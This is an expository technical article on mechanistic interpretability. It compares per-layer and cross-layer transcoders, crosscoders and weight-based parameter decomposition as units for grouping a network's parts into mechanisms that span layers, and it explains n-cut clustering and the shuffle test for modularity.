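# Grouping the parts of a neural network into mechanisms that span its layers

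## Why a network taken apart layer by layer has to be put back together

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. Developers choose the training procedure, but training sets the network's numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Most methods for the first step handle one layer or one weight matrix at a time. They split a computation that runs through several layers into pieces, and researchers then have to work out which pieces belong together. The obvious tools for this are clustering and community detection, which sort items into groups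 by the strength of the links between them.

### Layers, weights and the residual stream

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list in steps. Each step is a layer, and the numbers that a layer produces on a particular input are its activations. The network's weights, which stay fixed after training, are stored in matrices. Multiplying a weight matrix by a list of activations gives a new list. The simplest kind of block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its first matrix, $W_{in}$, maps the input to a row of neurons. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron separately (a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero), and a second matrix, $W_{out}$, maps the result back to the original size. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

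The language models behind today's chatbots are transformers, which alternate MLPs with attention layers that move information between positions in the text. Both kinds of layer take their input from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding (the vector that stands for the input word) and the outputs of all previous layers. Because layers only add to the stream, layer 2's output is still in the sum when layer 20 takes its input, unless something in between cancels it. The paper expresses the link between any two layers, however far apart, as "virtual weights", which are the later layer's input matrix multiplied by the earlier layer's output matrix. Layers are therefore steps in the order of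 execution, and a computation learned in training need not finish within one of them.

The parts that the architecture supplies are poor units of analysis. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the parallel sub-units of an attention layer. Whole layers seem too coarse, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that some representations in language models span several layers. Researchers have looked for better parts in the activations and in the weights.

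### Taking apart the activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations from one place in a larger one. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, so that $h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and too much activity in $z$. The list has to be longer than the vector because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a layer with $m$ dimensions may carry more than $m$ features at once. In an early demonstration, *Towards monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Good reconstruction alone does not show that such features match anything the network itself relies on.

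A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one place, and leaves open how the network computed it. Transcoders go some way towards filling that gap. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a wide, sparse substitute for an MLP, which takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

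Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{dec}$), which is its contribution to the output. Leaving attention aside, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same position equals the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the input, which makes links between features easier to trace. Links between sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP cannot be split this way, because the gradient through the MLP changes with the input, so a link measured on one sentence may not hold on the next. Transcoder features seem to be no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each without knowing which was which, they found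 a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

Both methods nonetheless produce a separate dictionary for each place where researchers apply them. If a network builds up one judgement over five layers, each of the five dictionaries may contain part of it, and nothing in the training identifies those parts as belonging together. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several layers, reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. The problem remains current because Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treat sparse autoencoders and transcoders as central methods for extracting features.

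### Taking apart the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the matrices themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l \,(V_c^l)^\top$$

Here $l$ labels the matrix and $c$ the piece. Each term, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector. It takes the dot product of $V_c$ with the incoming activations and outputs the fixed direction $U_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which leaves room for more operations than the matrix has dimensions.

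Each piece is confined to one matrix to save memory, even though the mechanisms may span several. The predecessor method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced, used pieces that each covered the entire network, so every piece took as much memory as the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed matrices containing about 28 million of a small language model's 67 million parameters, and ended with roughly 10,000 pieces in use. If each piece had covered all of those matrices, the 10,000 pieces would have required 280 billion numbers. A rank-one piece of one of the model's MLP matrices, which measure 768 by 3,072, requires 3,840 numbers.

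Memory limits therefore determine a subcomponent's boundaries, which don't indicate where a mechanism begins or ends. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that its training objective favours mechanisms that sit within a single layer.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions into rank-one pieces, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It looks for pieces of which the network needs as few as possible on any given input. The test of need is ablation, the removal or weakening of a piece to see what the output loses. Every subcomponent gets a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each input. In the 2025 version a tiny network, one per subcomponent, predicts $g$ from the dot product of $V_c$ with the activations. The training procedure then draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

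$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always keeps its full strength. At $g = 0.95$ the mask can weaken it by at most five percent, and at $g = 0$ the mask can set it to any strength from zero to full. The procedure runs the network with all its masked matrices and penalises any difference from the original output. A second penalty pushes every $g$ towards zero, and a third keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. Together, these penalties should keep $g$ high only where weakening the subcomponent would change the output.

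The random strengths matter because simply deleting subcomponents can mislead. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts. Deleting both changes nothing, so both would seem dispensable in a test that only removed them together, although removing either one alone spoils the output. Random masks will eventually weaken one and spare the other, but they may still rarely hit the most damaging combination among thousands of subcomponents. The 2026 paper addresses this weakness with adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Its training adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible within the permitted range, and a penalty on subcomponents that are active too often.

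On the 67-million-parameter model, with its 24 decomposed matrices, about 205 of VPD's subcomponents were needed at each position in the text, or about two percent of those in use. With random masks, however, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27 percent of its training compute. Searching for damaging masks produced a divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not be desirable, but these figures mean that any mechanisms assembled from the subcomponents are made of imperfect parts.

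### A toy network whose functions cross layers

The case for regrouping is clearest in a network small enough to have a known answer. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a toy network on 100 separate inputs $x_i$, each between −1 and 1 and nearly always zero. The correct output for each input is $y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The residual stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLPs have to supply the 100 ReLU terms with only 50 neurons, 25 in the first MLP and 25 in the second. The trained network computes each ReLU function using many neurons in both MLPs; one neuron per function would have covered only half of the functions.

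The decomposition treats the two kinds of matrix differently. In the input matrices, $W_{in}^1$ and $W_{in}^2$, each subcomponent is causally important for exactly one of the 100 functions. If the experimenter sets a single input to 0.75 and leaves the others at zero, one subcomponent in each MLP has high causal importance for that input's function. Each of these two subcomponents does part of the same computation, and their results add up in the residual stream. They look separate only because they are in different matrices. Joined together, they form one component, and the input matrices contain 100 such components, each spanning both MLPs.

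On the output side, $W_{out}^1$ and $W_{out}^2$ yield 50 subcomponents in total, all of which are causally important whichever input is active. They form a single component of rank 50 that carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream. These subcomponents need to be interpreted as a group because their individual directions are accidents of the training run, and a different set of 50 rank-one matrices with the same sum would work equally well. A version with three MLPs of 17 neurons each gave the same result, with 102 functions, 102 input-side components that span all three MLPs, and one output-side component of rank 51.

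This result shows that a mechanism can lie across layers and that a matrix-by-matrix method can recover its pieces. It does not show that an algorithm can reassemble them, since the experimenters knew the 100 functions in advance and could see the groups without a clustering step. In the one-MLP version of the toy model, the older method had split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, one per function. Even with the functions known, Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they were at first unsure whether the older or the newer result was right, and they attribute the older one to a badly chosen setting. They also report that the results for the two- and three-MLP networks vary with the random seed. The network is also a special case, built so that its functions had to share neurons.

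### Two meanings of "modular"

The hope behind all such work is that networks are modular, a word with two easily confused meanings. Bushnaq and colleagues use the functional sense in the 2026 paper, where a modular network is one "having distinct parts that do different things on different inputs". In the structural sense, a network is modular if its connections are dense within clusters and sparse between them. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity by patterns of connectivity alone. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compare the two families of definition and judge the relation between them to be unclear.

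Structure is much easier to measure than function. The usual measure of structure is the modularity score $Q$, the weight of links inside groups minus the weight expected in a random network whose nodes have the same total connections. Finding out what a part does requires experiments on it. Researchers therefore often treat dense clusters as evidence of separate functions, but this inference can fail in both directions.

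The toy network above has 100 separate functions but only 50 neurons, so its neurons can't be divided into a separate cluster for each function. A method that puts each neuron in one group therefore can't find the network's functional parts by grouping neurons.

Béna and Goodman (2025) tested the opposite failure, clusters without separate jobs, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They built networks from two densely connected modules of 25 neurons and varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between them. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even), so the modules needed to exchange only one bit, the parity of a digit. For this design $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no connections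 cross. They measured specialisation in three ways: how well each module's activity revealed each digit, how much damage removing a module caused, and how far a module's activity stayed the same when only the other module's digit changed. Specialisation was weak even above $Q = 0.4$, where fewer than about 11 percent of the possible cross-connections remain. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), two of its three measures began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, which corresponds to about one in a hundred possible cross-connections.

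This is strong evidence against inferring jobs from a fairly high $Q$ alone. But the experimenters imposed the clusters before training, and clusters that form during training might be a better guide to function. Specialisation also did increase with $Q$, though only at high values, and then steeply, so structure was not irrelevant. Anyone grouping the parts of a network has to decide whether a dense cluster counts as evidence that its members do one job, and how much further evidence is needed.

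## Choosing the units

To obtain parts that span layers, researchers can either train units that already cover several layers, so that much of the grouping happens during training, or train units confined to one layer or matrix and group them afterwards with a separate algorithm. They have tried the first approach on weights, where it took too much compute, and on activations, where it works at scale but the resulting units may misdescribe what the network does.

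### Whole-network components

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the method from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and looks for vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ that add up to it. A single $P_c$ can have entries in every matrix, so a component can span layers without being assembled from separate per-layer parts. APD learns these vectors by minimising three penalties.

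The faithfulness penalty is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and the sum of the components. For the minimality penalty, the procedure uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output on a given input. It then adds up only the highest-scoring components, runs the network on that sum alone, and penalises any departure from the original output. The simplicity penalty is

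$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is among those used and 0 otherwise, $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of the component's part in matrix $l$ (the strengths of the independent directions it acts on). A component pays for every direction it uses in every layer, so it should spread over several layers only where the network's own computation does.

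APD mostly recovered the correct mechanisms in toy networks. For the two-MLP network, which had 100 ReLU functions and 50 neurons, training started with 200 components because many were expected to fall out of use. It produced components that each computed one function with neurons from both MLPs, though more components covered two functions at once than in the one-MLP network. Removing half of the one-MLP network's components at random hardly changed the output if the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply if they weren't.

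Every component covers the whole network and a larger network may need more components, so memory use could in the worst case grow with the square of the parameter count. This made the method impractical for larger networks. Apollo Research, which developed the method, also called the optimisation "painfully brittle" in its announcement. It proposed a two-stage replacement that would first learn rank-one pieces, then group them to give the shortest description of the network. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition and VPD carried out the first stage, so grouping weight subcomponents is the postponed second stage of that plan.

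Postponing the grouping may change the result. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that VPD requires the network to tolerate any two unneeded rank-one pieces being removed separately, whereas pieces grouped into one component would only be weakened together. Training on ungrouped pieces is thus stricter than necessary, but the researchers don't know whether this matters in practice.

### Cross-layer transcoders

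The most developed units that span layers come from work on activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Anthropic's models using cross-layer transcoders. The per-layer transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues each approximate one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder approximates all the MLPs together, and a feature it finds at one layer can contribute to the output of every later MLP.

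At layer $\ell$ an encoder takes the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes the feature activations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone. Each feature therefore has its input at one layer only. Its output is another matter, because it has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for each later one. In a network with ten MLPs, a feature at layer 3 has eight decoder vectors. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is the sum of contributions from all features at that layer or earlier:

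$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training adjusts all encoders and decoders jointly to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. In the second, $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. Since tanh levels off at 1, this term comes close to counting the active features.

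Cross-layer transcoders are designed to avoid near-copies of features. If several successive MLPs strengthen the same signal, per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer, each activating the next, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature with several decoder vectors. Training thus groups features that would otherwise have to be clustered. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1. For a single prompt, an analogy between capitals, the average path from input word to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

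The substitute reproduces the original only in part. Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model using the largest transcoder, the resulting model agreed with the original on the most likely next word-piece for 50 percent of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure. Barez and colleagues still gave a figure of about 50 percent in November 2026.

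To study a single prompt, researchers use a corrected version that holds the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections guarantee that it matches the original exactly, so a more informative test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

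The advantage over per-layer transcoders depends on whether the two are compared at equal numbers of features or equal training compute. In example graphs for one prompt, with 10 million features of each kind, researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input words, rather than to reconstruction errors, with the cross-layer kind and 37% with the per-layer kind. But in a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder needs about L/2 times as many decoder parameters. At equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found it better on some measures and about level on others. They estimate that training 2 million features for a model with 2 billion parameters would take some 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take 3,844 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders.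 *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found the two kinds very similar as replacements for the MLPs in an image model, and preferred the cross-layer kind because it shows contributions between layers.

### Steps that a cross-layer feature can skip

The layers between layer 1 and layer 7 may repeatedly strengthen one signal, or they may compute something new from it. If they compute something new, a feature that contributes directly to the last layer leaves out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the training loss encourages this error.

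The main demonstration is a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The four neurons of the first MLP compute

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the single neuron of the second MLP computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is positive only when both pairs differ. The longer online version of the study describes what happened when the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder had second-layer features that depended on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as they should. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer at all. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, four of which each recognised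 one of the four input combinations that make the expression true and contributed directly to the final output. A reader of that circuit would conclude that the network solves the problem in one step, although cutting the link between its two MLPs breaks it.

This happens because the sparsity penalty rises little when an active feature gains more decoder vectors. Nine decoder vectors of equal length, when concatenated, have a norm only three times that of one, and the penalty grows by even less because tanh levels off. Nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty of one. A shortcut from an early layer is therefore likely to incur a smaller penalty than the true sequence of steps whenever it reconstructs the output equally well.

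Some evidence from language models fits this account. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained under matched conditions had similar numbers in every layer. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from features in its first two layers, whereas the contribution from per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth. But signals that really do persist from an early layer would produce the same pattern.

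A case study on Gemma-2-2B compared per-layer transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder on a phrase from the MIT software licence, "sublicense, and/or sell", where the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders showed two late groups of features, one promoting forms of "sell" and one promoting present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", even in an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorisation. The true mechanism is unknown, and the intermediate step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

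Ameisen and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. In their Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also contained a Denmark feature that reinforced the Copenhagen features and was reinforced by them. The cross-layer graph does not show this loop, and they write that the cross-layer account is unfaithful if the original model contains it. A commenter on the online version doubted that unfaithfulness matters unless it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy experiment did not test. The researchers welcomed such a test but replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently.

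The proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that nine vectors would incur nine times the penalty of one. Another commenter tried this on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in the spread of active features across layers. This single informal trial is weak evidence that the joined-up norm is not the main cause.

Per-layer transcoders can also depart from the true mechanism. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a toy model of the absolute-value function in which this can happen within a single layer. The toy XOR network also has only 16 inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy. Still, per-layer transcoders are the safer choice for grouping units, because a clustering algorithm can join the near-copies they leave separate but cannot recover a step that a cross-layer feature has absorbed.

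### Crosscoders

Crosscoders span layers at the input end as well. A crosscoder takes the activations $x_\ell$ from all $L$ chosen layers, combines them into one sparse list of feature activations $z$, and rebuilds every layer from that list:

$$z = \mathcal{S}\!\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b^{enc}\Big)\right), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell^{dec}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ keeps only the largest values, $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ are the encoder and decoder for layer $\ell$, and the $b$ terms are constants. Like sparse autoencoders, crosscoders describe activations, not the computation that produces them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a crosscoder on an 18-layer model reached a lower loss than per-layer autoencoders with the same total number of features.

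The shared list suggests that each feature belongs to many layers, and the decoder weights seem to confirm it. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether the features depend on many layers in practice. They set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input, measured the average relative change $S_i^\ell$ in the activation of feature $i$, and repeated this for every layer. The functional coherence of the feature is then

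$$c_i^f = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

which is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and $L$ if it depends equally on all of them. With eight layers, the same ratio computed from decoder weights averaged above 7. Functional coherence averaged about 2. A typical crosscoder feature, in other words, is driven by one or two layers, whatever its weights suggest.

Demou and colleagues give two reasons. The reconstruction loss scores each layer separately, so nothing ties a feature's role at one layer to its role at another, and nothing penalises a feature for relying on a single layer. Their modified crosscoder, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors and hides each layer's input with a probability of 5 percent during training. Making both changes roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither change did so alone. At the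 extremes, a feature that responded to US states and cities scored 6.9 and a digit detector scored 1.0. A language model used as a judge found 3,319 features with a coherent meaning in Gemma2-2B's fmxcoder, against 405 in the standard crosscoder.

Demou and colleagues also tested how well features identified categories of text. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, the standard crosscoder scored 47.4, per-layer autoencoders 65.0 and the full fmxcoder 68.1. The best score, 74.3, came from the version with shared factors but no hidden layers, whose features still depended on about two layers. These scores are not enough to conclude that spanning layers makes features more useful. Low coherence is also ambiguous, because a signal that persists in the residual stream is available at many layers and an encoder may need only one copy of it. The experiments covered eight locations in the middle of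 each model, with one training run per variant. For grouping, it is safe to conclude that decoder weights are poor evidence that a unit belongs to several layers.

### Transcoders against weight subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with both kinds of transcoder on their 67-million-parameter model. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active units. This gave VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on the output of each MLP. The researchers therefore retrained the transcoders on the final output too.

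When substitutes replace all four MLPs, each encoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or the altered model's activations, which include the errors of earlier substitutes (error-propagating inputs). A substitute that computes what the MLP computes should do about equally well with either kind of input. The table gives the rise in prediction loss over the original model's 2.71.

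| Units | Evaluated as trained | Evaluated in the other mode |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, error-propagating inputs | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Cross-layer transcoders followed the same pattern. A rise of 0.3 in the loss means that the model's probability for the correct next word-piece falls by about a quarter on average (as a geometric mean), and a rise of 3 means that it falls to about a twentieth. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors in a particular setting, instead of imitating each MLP. Transcoders trained singly, with the rest of the model intact, did best when they replaced one MLP at a time, which raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19. Replacing all four MLPs at once raised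 it by 0.56 to 0.99.

The researchers who ran this comparison invented VPD, and the best transcoders beat it when tested in the mode they were trained in. VPD is steady across both test modes because its training weakens randomly chosen subcomponents in randomly chosen matrices, which resembles both modes, whereas each transcoder was trained in only one. A transcoder trained on a mixture would have been a fairer comparison. The result still matters for grouping, because if features owe part of their behaviour to the errors of other features, some of the links between them belong to the substitute model and not to the network.

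A transcoder does not always find new units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined six Gemma transcoders. In the late layers, features that closely resemble single neurons accounted for nearly all of the match between the transcoder's local behaviour and the MLP's, and plain neurons matched the MLP's local behaviour even better.

### Feature splitting and what it does to clusters

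A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each relevant feature was active on only some of them. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Each narrow feature may be meaningful, representing for example a particular kind of context that calls for "during", but even then the size of the dictionary determines how finely it divides the network.

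Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting by training each method at several sizes. In both kinds of transcoder, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times the capacity of the main decomposition. The count of roughly 10,000 for the main decomposition uses a different threshold. They then matched units between small and large versions by the direction of their outputs, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the features in a per-layer transcoder with a dictionary of 4,000, 57.0 percent had more than one match in the version with 32,000. Over the same eightfold increase, 2.7 percent of VPD's subcomponents had more than one match. Not every multiple match is a split, because two features can share an output direction and still respond to different things, but the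 gap is large and the same pattern held at similarity thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

VPD discourages splitting because its reconstruction must stay accurate when random masks switch inactive subcomponents back on. If ten specialised copies replaced one subcomponent and only one was marked as important on each input, the masks would switch on some of the others, the combined output would be too large, and the reconstruction would fail. Transcoder training doesn't penalise splitting in this way, since inactive features contribute nothing to the output.

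Splitting interferes with clustering. Suppose a feature is active on the same 1,000 inputs as a feature in a later layer. If the earlier feature splits into ten, each active on a different 100 of those inputs, the ten are never active together. A method that links units by coactivation then finds no direct link among them, although they have the same function, and each one's overlap with the later feature drops from complete to a tenth. A method that links units by similar output directions groups the ten into a tight cluster, but this only reassembles the original feature and doesn't show how layers work together.

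The number of links grows too. If two connected features each split into five, one link can become 25, so a score that depends on link density may change with dictionary size even if the network doesn't. Splitting also makes removal tests less informative. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found cross-layer transcoders so redundant that removing any one feature had no effect in most cases. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed alone. To handle splitting, Ameisen and colleagues merged related features by hand into "supernodes". An automatic method would have to merge the fragments before looking for mechanisms, or at least repeat the clustering at several dictionary sizes and keep the groups that persist.

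### What speaks for each unit

Cross-layer transcoders have the strongest record on large models, and their short paths make them the natural choice for a readable account of one prompt. They are less suited to later clustering, because training has already done some of the grouping in ways the user can't easily inspect or undo. Anyone clustering cross-layer features should check a sample against per-layer transcoders, particularly where most active features are in the first layers.

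Per-layer transcoders take less compute per feature and keep intermediate steps separate. The clustering algorithm has more to do, because it must handle chains of near-copies as well as split features, but its decisions can be inspected. Features from transcoders trained in the usual way are also more consistent across random seeds than VPD's subcomponents. Crosscoders are better suited to following a signal through the layers than to explaining how the network computes it.

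Weight subcomponents seem the best units to group in principle. They are pieces of the network's own matrices, their number doesn't grow with the dictionary, and they cover attention, which transcoders leave out. The omission can be serious. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text, the transcoder graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. VPD also decomposes the attention matrices, and most of the subcomponents it found there span several attention heads. So far, the evidence for subcomponents comes from toy networks and small language models, and the largest model fully decomposed has four layers. For now, anyone working on a model of practical size will probably group transcoder features instead.

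## Testing whether a trained network splits into clusters

A clustering algorithm returns groups even from random numbers, so grouping a network's units first requires evidence that the network has groups to find. Most research on this question uses neurons, because they need no decomposition and the weights between them can serve as links. The usual test compares a trained network with scrambled copies of itself. Later studies adapted the version in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020).

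### Measuring separation with n-cut

Filan and colleagues turn a multilayer perceptron into a graph whose nodes are its neurons, input pixels and outputs. Two nodes in adjacent layers share an edge whose weight $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so negative connections count as much as positive ones of the same strength. The graph omits biases (constants that neurons add to their inputs) and neurons with no remaining connections. It depends only on the weights, so the choice of test data can't affect it.

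The degree of a neuron, $d_i$, is the total weight of its edges. For a group of neurons $X$, the volume $\mathrm{vol}(X)$ is the sum of its members' degrees, and $W(X,\bar{X})$ is the total weight of the edges between $X$ and the rest of the network. The n-cut (short for normalised cut) of a division into $k$ groups is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

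The normalized cut is low when most of each group's edge weight is inside the group. Dividing by the volume discourages tiny groups, because a single neuron has no internal edges and so adds 1, the maximum for any group, to the total.

The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by $k$, which gives the average share of a group's link weight that leads outside the group, counting each internal link twice, once for each end. Completely separate groups score 0. With four equal groups chosen at random, about three quarters of the link weight would lead outside, giving an n-cut of about 3.

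### Spectral clustering on a six-neuron network

Suppose a network has two inputs (a and b), two hidden neurons (c and d) and two outputs (e and f). The edges a–c, b–d, c–e and d–f have weight 4, and the edges a–d, b–c, c–f and d–e have weight 1. The inputs and outputs then have degree 5, and the hidden neurons have degree 10. The obvious groups are {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}. Each has a volume of 20, and the four weak edges between them have a total weight of 4, so

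$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{4}{20} + \frac{4}{20} = 0.4$$

A fifth of each group's link weight is on links that leave the group. Putting the two inputs in one group and everything else in the other gives a much worse score, 10/10 + 10/30, or about 1.33.

With six neurons it is possible to check every division. With a thousand there are far too many, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier problem where membership of a group can take any numerical value and then rounds the answer to definite groups. It has four steps:

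1. Put the edge weights in a matrix $A$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the normalised Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}A$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that multiplication by $L$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is small, strongly linked neurons have similar numbers.
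3. Use the $k$ lists as coordinates, so that each neuron becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1, 1, 1.6 and 2. The first eigenvector has the same number for every neuron. The second is +1 for a, c and e and −1 for b, d and f. The six neurons are therefore at only two points, and k-means groups a, c and e together and b, d and f together. No two-way division can have an n-cut below the sum of the two smallest eigenvalues, so 0.4 is the best possible score. In a real network the points scatter, and the algorithm finds only an approximately good division.

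### The shuffle test

An n-cut means little without a comparison, because any layered network can be divided fairly well by cutting between layers, which severs only the edges at the cut. The shuffle test uses shuffled copies of the trained network as a null model. Filan and colleagues make each copy by randomly permuting the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the number of zeros and the distribution of weights in each layer but destroys their arrangement. They cluster 320 such copies in the same way as the trained network. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all of them, they count it as significantly clusterable, with a p-value below 1/320.

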